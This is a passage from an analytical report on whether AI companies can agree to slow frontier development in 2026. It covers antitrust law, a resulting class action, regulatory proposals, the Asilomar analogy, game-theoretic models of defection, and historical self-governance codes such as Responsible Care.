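The accord was joint, unlike the summer's halts, but it did not cover the same thing. None of its four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, which may be why Meta could sign it two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". A board committee can dismiss a manager who ignores an audit, so the controls may work well in a company that wants them to. But if the board itself decides that a deadline matters more, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule it.

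Baker Botts also describes pressure from existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how to use liability law against them.

### The antitrust obstacle

Unlike most scientists who agree to postpone experiments, AI companies sell competing products, and agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under American competition law. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had mentioned the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause.

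Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal in themselves, without asking whether the effects were good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court saw an agreement to slow AI development as a plain restriction on output, a safety justification would probably not save it. Companies would face much less legal risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, but that agreement would not commit any of them to slow down.

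The main precedent is a problem for any profession that wants to govern itself. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers ethics rule barring members from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

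On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California, claiming that the companies behind those products had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim (SpaceXAI is Musk's company). The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the executives replied publicly to Amodei. They also argue that it began to take shape in July, and cite the staff statement as evidence. Employees' calls for a joint slowdown may therefore be used as evidence against their employers.

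The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic version of the Associated Press report. They will have to show that an agreement existed, and a few approving posts on social media are weak evidence of one.

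Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and suggested that the government mediate, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. AI companies nonetheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

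Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies wanted protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy would help laboratories warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it does not settle whether they may agree on when to release models.

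In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. This seems the most practical option for a narrow agreement, such as a common test before release. But a letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and it could hardly cover a general promise to progress more slowly.

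### New proposals in November

By early December 2026 the companies had announced no joint agreement to limit the pace of development. Their proposals of 30 November mostly asked governments to act. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and asked for a law that would include risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said companies should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

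Amodei now says openly that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic still postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, which makes it different from the summer's halts. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety work and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one.

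The law Amodei proposes would lengthen that wait from 14 days to between 60 and 90. The difference is a fair measure of how much more restraint Anthropic is willing to accept if its rivals must accept it too. Anthropic may also change the 14-day wait, since Amodei presents all these measures as trials.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because small developers, unlike large laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. Amodei would apply the law only to the leading companies, which partly answers this objection but leaves out smaller models that people can download and modify. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can set an example of safety, and that its safety standard is still far too low to justify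 the race.

### The dispute over the 1975 analogy

Several commentators in 2026 compared the AI companies with the molecular biologists of Asilomar. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, a radio report for NPR's Planet Money, describes both cases as collective-action problems and says the biologists solved theirs by pausing the race until they had safety practices. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* makes a similar comparison with the biologists who renounced mirror life in 2024, and raises the possibility that the stakes in AI are too high for anyone to imitate them.

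The analogy with recombinant DNA research has some force, because those researchers were also rivals and they stopped before anyone had won the prizes they were competing for. In one respect AI companies should find agreement easier, because only a handful of them can train the most capable models and most of their leaders have said publicly that they want to slow down. In 1939, Leo Szilard could not get French physicists to express a similar willingness to hold back.

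El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* argues that the differences matter more. In 1975 the alarm came from a national academy and scientists who understood the techniques. Now, the article says, it comes from extremely rich businessmen warning about techniques that only their own companies understand and control, in a field ruled by business and geopolitics. This overlooks the hundreds of researchers who signed in July, but they asked a government for help because they could not stop the work themselves, which supports the article's point about who is in charge. The commercial pressure is also far greater. Robert Cook-Deegan doubted that even the biologists would have held back indefinitely with large rewards waiting, and AI companies are already receiving such rewards.

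Berg's group asked for a halt to certain types of experiment, and a colleague could tell whether somebody had done one. A promise to develop AI more slowly is harder to check because the company has to specify a baseline. Capability thresholds might provide one, but Amodei's November proposal leaves the numbers to a future agency.

Foreign rivals complicate any agreement further. The Soviet delegates at Asilomar accepted the consensus. Amodei, by contrast, wants to slow American companies without giving up the American lead, and to limit China's access to advanced chips. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to join a pause that is partly meant to keep it behind. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help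 with accidents but does not limit what either side builds.

The American government's attitude is perhaps the largest difference from Asilomar. The National Institutes of Health adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a "hoax" and rejected calls for regulation. By early December, companies that appeared to agree on slowing down faced a class action, and no federal law required any of them to slow down.

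## Under what conditions do voluntary codes hold?

Most leaders of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that they wanted to slow down, but by early December they had not agreed on a joint limit. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist with no legal powers, stopped American publication of sensitive fission research within a few weeks by writing to journal editors. Many people in both fields wanted restraint, so goodwill alone doesn't explain the difference. Two simple models show that much of the outcome also depends on how many groups must comply and how soon others notice a breach.

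### One defector among many

Suppose n groups could each do something that a code forbids. Each does it with probability p, and they decide independently. All of them comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table below uses an illustrative p of 2%, because nobody has measured the figure for any of these fields. It also uses 12, the number of companies that published or updated AI safety plans in 2025, and 39, the number of researchers who announced the bird flu moratorium in 2012.

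| Number of groups | Chance of at least one defection if p is 2% | Highest p that keeps this chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 0.9% |
| 39 | 55% | 0.27% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 0.02% |

The risk of defection grows with time as well as with the number of groups. If each of twelve groups has a 2% chance of defecting in any one year, the chance that at least one defects rises to 91% over a decade. A pause of a few months, like the one molecular biologists kept in 1974, is therefore much easier to maintain than a permanent norm.

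A clean record is weak evidence that p, the chance that any one signatory defects, is low. No signatory is known to have broken the bird flu moratorium, but the chance of no defections would have been 45% if p were 2%, and about 6% if p were 7%.

Real groups don't decide independently. They read the same papers, and a war or a new technique can tempt them all at once. When their decisions tend to coincide, the formula overstates the chance of at least one defection. Groups also differ in how much they want to go ahead, and if a few are much keener than the rest while the average p stays at 2%, the formula understates that chance.

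The effect of a single defection depends on the type of danger. In 1974 biologists mainly feared laboratory accidents. If 98% of similar laboratories hold back from a risky experiment, the risk of an accident falls by about 98%. But if one group out of 500 publishes a dangerous method or a model's weights, the restraint of the other 499 has only delayed the release.

### The unilateralist's curse

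Scientists who break a voluntary code need not be selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when several people can each act alone, harmful actions happen too often even if everyone acts for the common good. Suppose several scientists could each publish the same result, and none of them knows that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each scientist estimates the result's value to the world with some random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. The result therefore gets published if even the most optimistic scientist's estimate is positive.

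In their model, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a scientist acting alone publishes by mistake about 16% of the time, which is p in the formula above. The chance that at least one scientist publishes is about 50% with four scientists and 58% with five. None of them is biased, and the average of their estimates would usually have given the right answer.

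Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often. They describe three ways to follow it:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the danger.
- Each person can allow for the fact that, if they are the one who acts, they are probably the most optimistic. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54. For four people the threshold is 1.
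- Each person can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. The paper's examples include the recombinant DNA moratorium and the journals' agreement of 2003 to screen manuscripts.

If only people capable of doing the work may vote, the vote excludes those who thought it dangerous and never developed the skills. The biologists who abandoned mirror cells could be excluded this way in ten years, when the laboratories able to build such cells might all belong to people who wanted to build them.

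The same arithmetic works against codes that require unanimity, because one person can block an initiative that everyone else supports. If each of 80 members has a 2% chance of objecting on principle, there is an 80% chance that at least one will. Maurer's mutation biologists had roughly this problem. Their plan began to fall apart when three of about 80 members objected to holding a vote.

The main objection to the principle of conformity comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if people had always followed it, since dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, treats this as a concession that the historical record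 doesn't support their argument. That goes a little too far, because Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may be more likely to remember dissenters whose actions turned out well than those who did harm.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the different criticism that people wrongly think of the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any kind of agent. Someone who allows for their own fallibility can avoid much of it. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation.

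Conformity is easiest to defend when a mistake can't be undone. Others can later correct a dissenter who wrongly promotes a harmless theory, but nobody can withdraw a published model. But conformity would be a bad rule for reporting misconduct. In San Francisco in 1977, several scientists knew about the uncertified plasmid and conformed by saying nothing.

### How soon others notice

A code must also survive people who know that they are breaking it and expect to gain. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same parties choose again and again whether to cooperate. Suppose that in each round a laboratory receives

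- T if it defects while the others hold back,
- R if everybody holds back,
- P once restraint has collapsed and everybody goes ahead,

where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. Let δ (delta) be the weight that the laboratory gives to a benefit one round later, compared with the same benefit now. It is a number between 0 and 1. It is low if the laboratory is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last.

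If the others detect a defection after k rounds and then abandon the code, the defector receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that. A laboratory that complies receives R forever. Adding up the weighted benefits and multiplying both sides by (1 − δ), compliance is at least as good as defection if

R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ,

which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The lowest δ at which restraint holds then depends on how long detection takes:

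| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience. Laboratories with a δ of 0.8 will keep to the code if others detect a breach within three rounds, but not if it takes four. This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who could shorten the detection delay k from years to weeks. AI companies find restraint difficult partly because a company that expects one rival to win the whole market soon has little reason to value later rounds.

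The lowest δ also depends on the payoffs. If a larger prize raises T from 5 to 9, the lowest δ for k = 4 rises from 0.84 to 0.93. Breit's scheme reduced the prize by letting physicists keep the original dates of their discoveries, so they gained less by publishing early. If a worse collapse lowers P from 1 to −5, the lowest δ for k = 4 falls from 0.84 to 0.67, because defectors have more to lose.

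In the model, the others punish a defector by resuming the forbidden work, which is an odd response if the work is dangerous. Research communities more often refuse to fund or publish the defector. This also reduces what the defector gains after detection, without anyone having to do the dangerous work. The model does not fit actions that need only one round. For example, once somebody has published an AI model's weights, detecting the release quickly doesn't help.

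### Conditions drawn from past cases

Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for these conditions in the historical record. It was a summer project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with severe risks from AI. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and rated how closely it resembled AI development. Seven seemed fairly similar, and enough information was available on six of them. These include the physicists of 1939–40, Asilomar, the biology journals, and efforts by synthetic biologists, DNA manufacturers and nanotechnologists.

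Loke found five conditions that seemed to favour self-governance:

- **Salient risk.** Something has happened that makes the danger believable. In nanotechnology little had, and the effort failed.
- **A small field.** Szilard could contact many of the leading physicists himself. Four companies controlled 80% of the market when DNA manufacturers adopted their standards.
- **Gatekeepers.** Journals, funders or large customers support the code. Synthetic biologists lacked such support and failed.
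- **Eminent scientists.** At least a few respected researchers support the effort, though not everyone has to.
- **The shadow of hierarchy.** The government may step in if the field does nothing.

Loke acknowledges that the study covers only six cases, many of them from biotechnology, that the ratings are subjective, and that a chronological story can make events look like causes. A more important limit here is that Loke asked what makes self-governance more likely to occur, not whether people later comply. Public alarm, for example, may persuade a field to write a code without making anyone follow it.

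Maurer, whose work Loke drew on, puts more weight on pressure from large customers. That suggests a problem for AI companies, whose customers mostly want better models sooner.

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared meadows, forests and irrigation water for generations, and derived eight design principles from them. In the systems that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and the people who had to follow the rules had a say in them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, and there were easy ways to settle disputes. Governments recognised the users' right to organise, and in large systems small groups belonged to bigger ones.

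Scientific codes rarely have the monitors or graduated penalties that Ostrom describes. The protein designers' code of 2024 has neither. The recombinant DNA guidelines had local committees to oversee the work, but the main penalty was losing a grant, which is severe for a small offence.

### The shadow of hierarchy

In the second model, a threat of regulation works by lowering P, because researchers may face a law written by people who don't understand their work if restraint collapses. The threat has to be believable and depend on what the researchers do. It gives them no reason to restrain themselves if regulation will come anyway, or if it never will.

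The recombinant DNA bills before Congress in the 1970s met both conditions. AI companies faced a much weaker threat in September 2026, when the president rejected calls for regulation.

Even a believable threat of legislation does not solve the collective-action problem. A law would burden every laboratory, including those that had kept to the code, so each would like the others to do the work of preventing it. The threat encourages a field to adopt a code, but making individual laboratories comply requires someone who can single out those that don't.

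American nuclear power companies had such an arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. According to a study they cite, the institute was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Besides the threat of going to the regulator, the institute had the advantage of working in an industry with few companies and little competition.

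Self-governance does not always require the threat of state regulation, known as the "shadow of hierarchy". Loke found no such threat behind the physicists' secrecy of 1940. State involvement also does not always make rules stricter. After DNA manufacturers had agreed on two sets of standards, the US health department published guidance that was weaker than either.

### What the chemical industry's code changed

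King and Lenox mainly studied Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American chemical trade association, introduced in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that these codes appeared only in industries that citizens and officials saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

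Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what a company should organise but did not set required results. For instance, a company could save office paper to meet a requirement to reduce waste. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

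The programme faced a salient risk and a threat of regulation, and it had the support of the industry's leading firms, but nobody outside the companies checked compliance. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already pointed to collective-action problems in the programme. King and Lenox (2000) set out to measure its effect on pollution.

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each factory's emissions were above or below that level.

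Firms in the programme tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar firms when the programme began. From 1990 to 1996 their relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

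The slower improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. They also warned that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members improved, but non-members improved at least as much without the code.

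King and Lenox give two explanations that apply well beyond the chemical industry. One is that poor performers can join a code to hide among good ones. The other is that members were trying to protect their industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by influencing public opinion. Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging that reputation. A scientific community that writes a code to preserve its freedom from regulation is similarly tempted to concentrate on looking responsible.

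Firms chose whether to join, so a difference in pollution between members and non-members may reflect the kind of firm that joins rather than the effect of the code. To separate the two, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution, such as whether it belonged to the association before the programme existed. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme.

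The same two economists found that participation reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they compared members with similar non-members, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that accidents can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, so managers already wanted to prevent them and could use the advice. Codes may work better when they help people do something already in their interest.

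In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman, Yosie, defended the programme by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. His reply answers the criticism about enforcement for later years but does not dispute the earlier results. Outside certification would not necessarily have reduced pollution, because an auditor can confirm that a company has the right procedures while its emissions stay the same.

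Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the wider research on voluntary pollution programmes as sharply divided, with some studies finding them quite effective and others finding them useless or harmful. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named three features of the effective ones: pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had a threat of regulation and a forum for revising the rules, but NIH relied heavily on universities to report their own breaches.

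### Does reading a code change decisions?

A code might also work without penalties, by reminding people what they ought to do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

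Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then answered 11 questions about what they would do in difficult situations, such as whether to take confidential data home to finish a job. Each question offered two actions and an "unsure" option.

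The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any question, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had apparently not looked at the code did not change this result. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that maintaining a code was admirable, but that the team could find no effect on developers' decisions.

The samples were so small that the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the same action, compared with 50% of those who did not. Even this gap was not statistically significant after they corrected for asking 11 questions. They also measured what people said they would do, in situations simpler than real ones. Of the earlier studies they cite from other fields, six found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two found no effect.

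The experiment did find one possible influence, which was awareness of a past scandal. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), which summarises software research for programmers, notes that this sample was small. Students who follow the news may also differ from the others in ways that affected their answers. Still, the result fits Loke's point about salient risk, since a known disaster may persuade people more than a principle does.

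The experiment tested a document that participants had not helped to write, and they had no colleagues at the company who might disapprove of them. It is therefore good evidence against relying on a text alone, and a text is roughly all that signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles have. It provides little evidence about codes that funders or journals enforce.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows how the main cases score on Loke's five conditions and on whether others could easily see a breach. The scores are judgements, and someone else who knew the same histories might change several of them. For the chemical industry, "eminent support" means support from the leading companies.

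| Case | Salient risk | Small field | Gatekeepers | Eminent support | Threat of regulation | Visible breaches | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Collapsed when the French published |
| Fission censorship, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Held until the state took over |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held, then became funding rules |
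| Cryptography review, 1980s | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Faded after about a decade |
| Responsible Care, 1989–96 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No measured benefit for pollution |
| DNA screening, since 2009 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Many suppliers do not screen |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held for a year; the dispute continued |
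| Embryo editing, since 2015 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One known breach; the norm survives |
| GPT-2 release, 2019 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Students released a copy first |
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Often vague; a checklist replaced them |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No leading company paused |
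| Protein design code, 2024 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Nobody has measured compliance |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too early to test |
| AI company slowdown, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Separate halts but no joint limit |

A small field and eminent supporters may be necessary for an ambitious agreement, but they are clearly not enough. Nearly every effort had some famous supporters, and the fields whose efforts failed in 1939, 2023 and 2026 were all small.

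The presence of a gatekeeper better distinguishes the codes that held from those that did not. The three restraints that held most clearly, those of 1940, 1974 and 2012, all had funders or editors who could refuse researchers funding or publication. Of the five cases with no gatekeeper, only the cryptography review and Responsible Care lasted long. The review required little of authors, and Responsible Care had no measured benefit for pollution. A gatekeeper must also be able to check whether researchers have followed the rule. NeurIPS could reject a paper for lacking an impact statement, but it had no good way to tell whether the author had thought about the paper's impact. Researchers can also evade gatekeepers, as He Jiankui did by editing embryos in secret.

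The physicists are the most informative comparison because the 1939 pact and the 1940 censorship involved the same science and many of the same people. Within about a year, war had broken out, a national academy and journal editors had backed the scheme, and French agreement no longer mattered. Nobody can say which of these changes was decisive, but none of them was a threat of regulation.

Voluntary restraint can also hold without achieving its purpose. In *We've Been Here Before*, a history of earlier attempts to govern new technologies, Aidinoff and Kaiser report that Soviet physicists noticed how few fission papers the *Physical Review* was publishing. They took this as confirmation that the subject had military uses and pressed their own government harder. Even compliance can be uncertain. Sundaram says only that biologists kept the 1974 moratorium "as far as it is possible to know".

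The table leaves out the burden of complying, which appears important under the second model. The cryptography review rarely delayed a paper, and the recombinant DNA rules became looser within a few years. The AI companies would have had to give up revenue for an unknown period. The burden is hard to score separately because people who regard a danger as serious also tend to say the sacrifice is worth it.

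There are also too few cases to isolate the effect of any one condition. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 14 rows. The rows are not independent either, because organisers since 1975 have deliberately copied Asilomar, and Berg and Baltimore took part in both Asilomar and the later debate over embryo editing.

Selection bias and hindsight make the pattern look clearer than it was. Historians write about efforts that succeeded or failed dramatically, while a laboratory that quietly dropped a project leaves no record. Loke excluded a seventh case partly because there was too little information on it. Anyone scoring these cases also knows how they ended. In 1940, Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep a measurement secret, but after Hiroshima it is easy to call the danger at that time salient.
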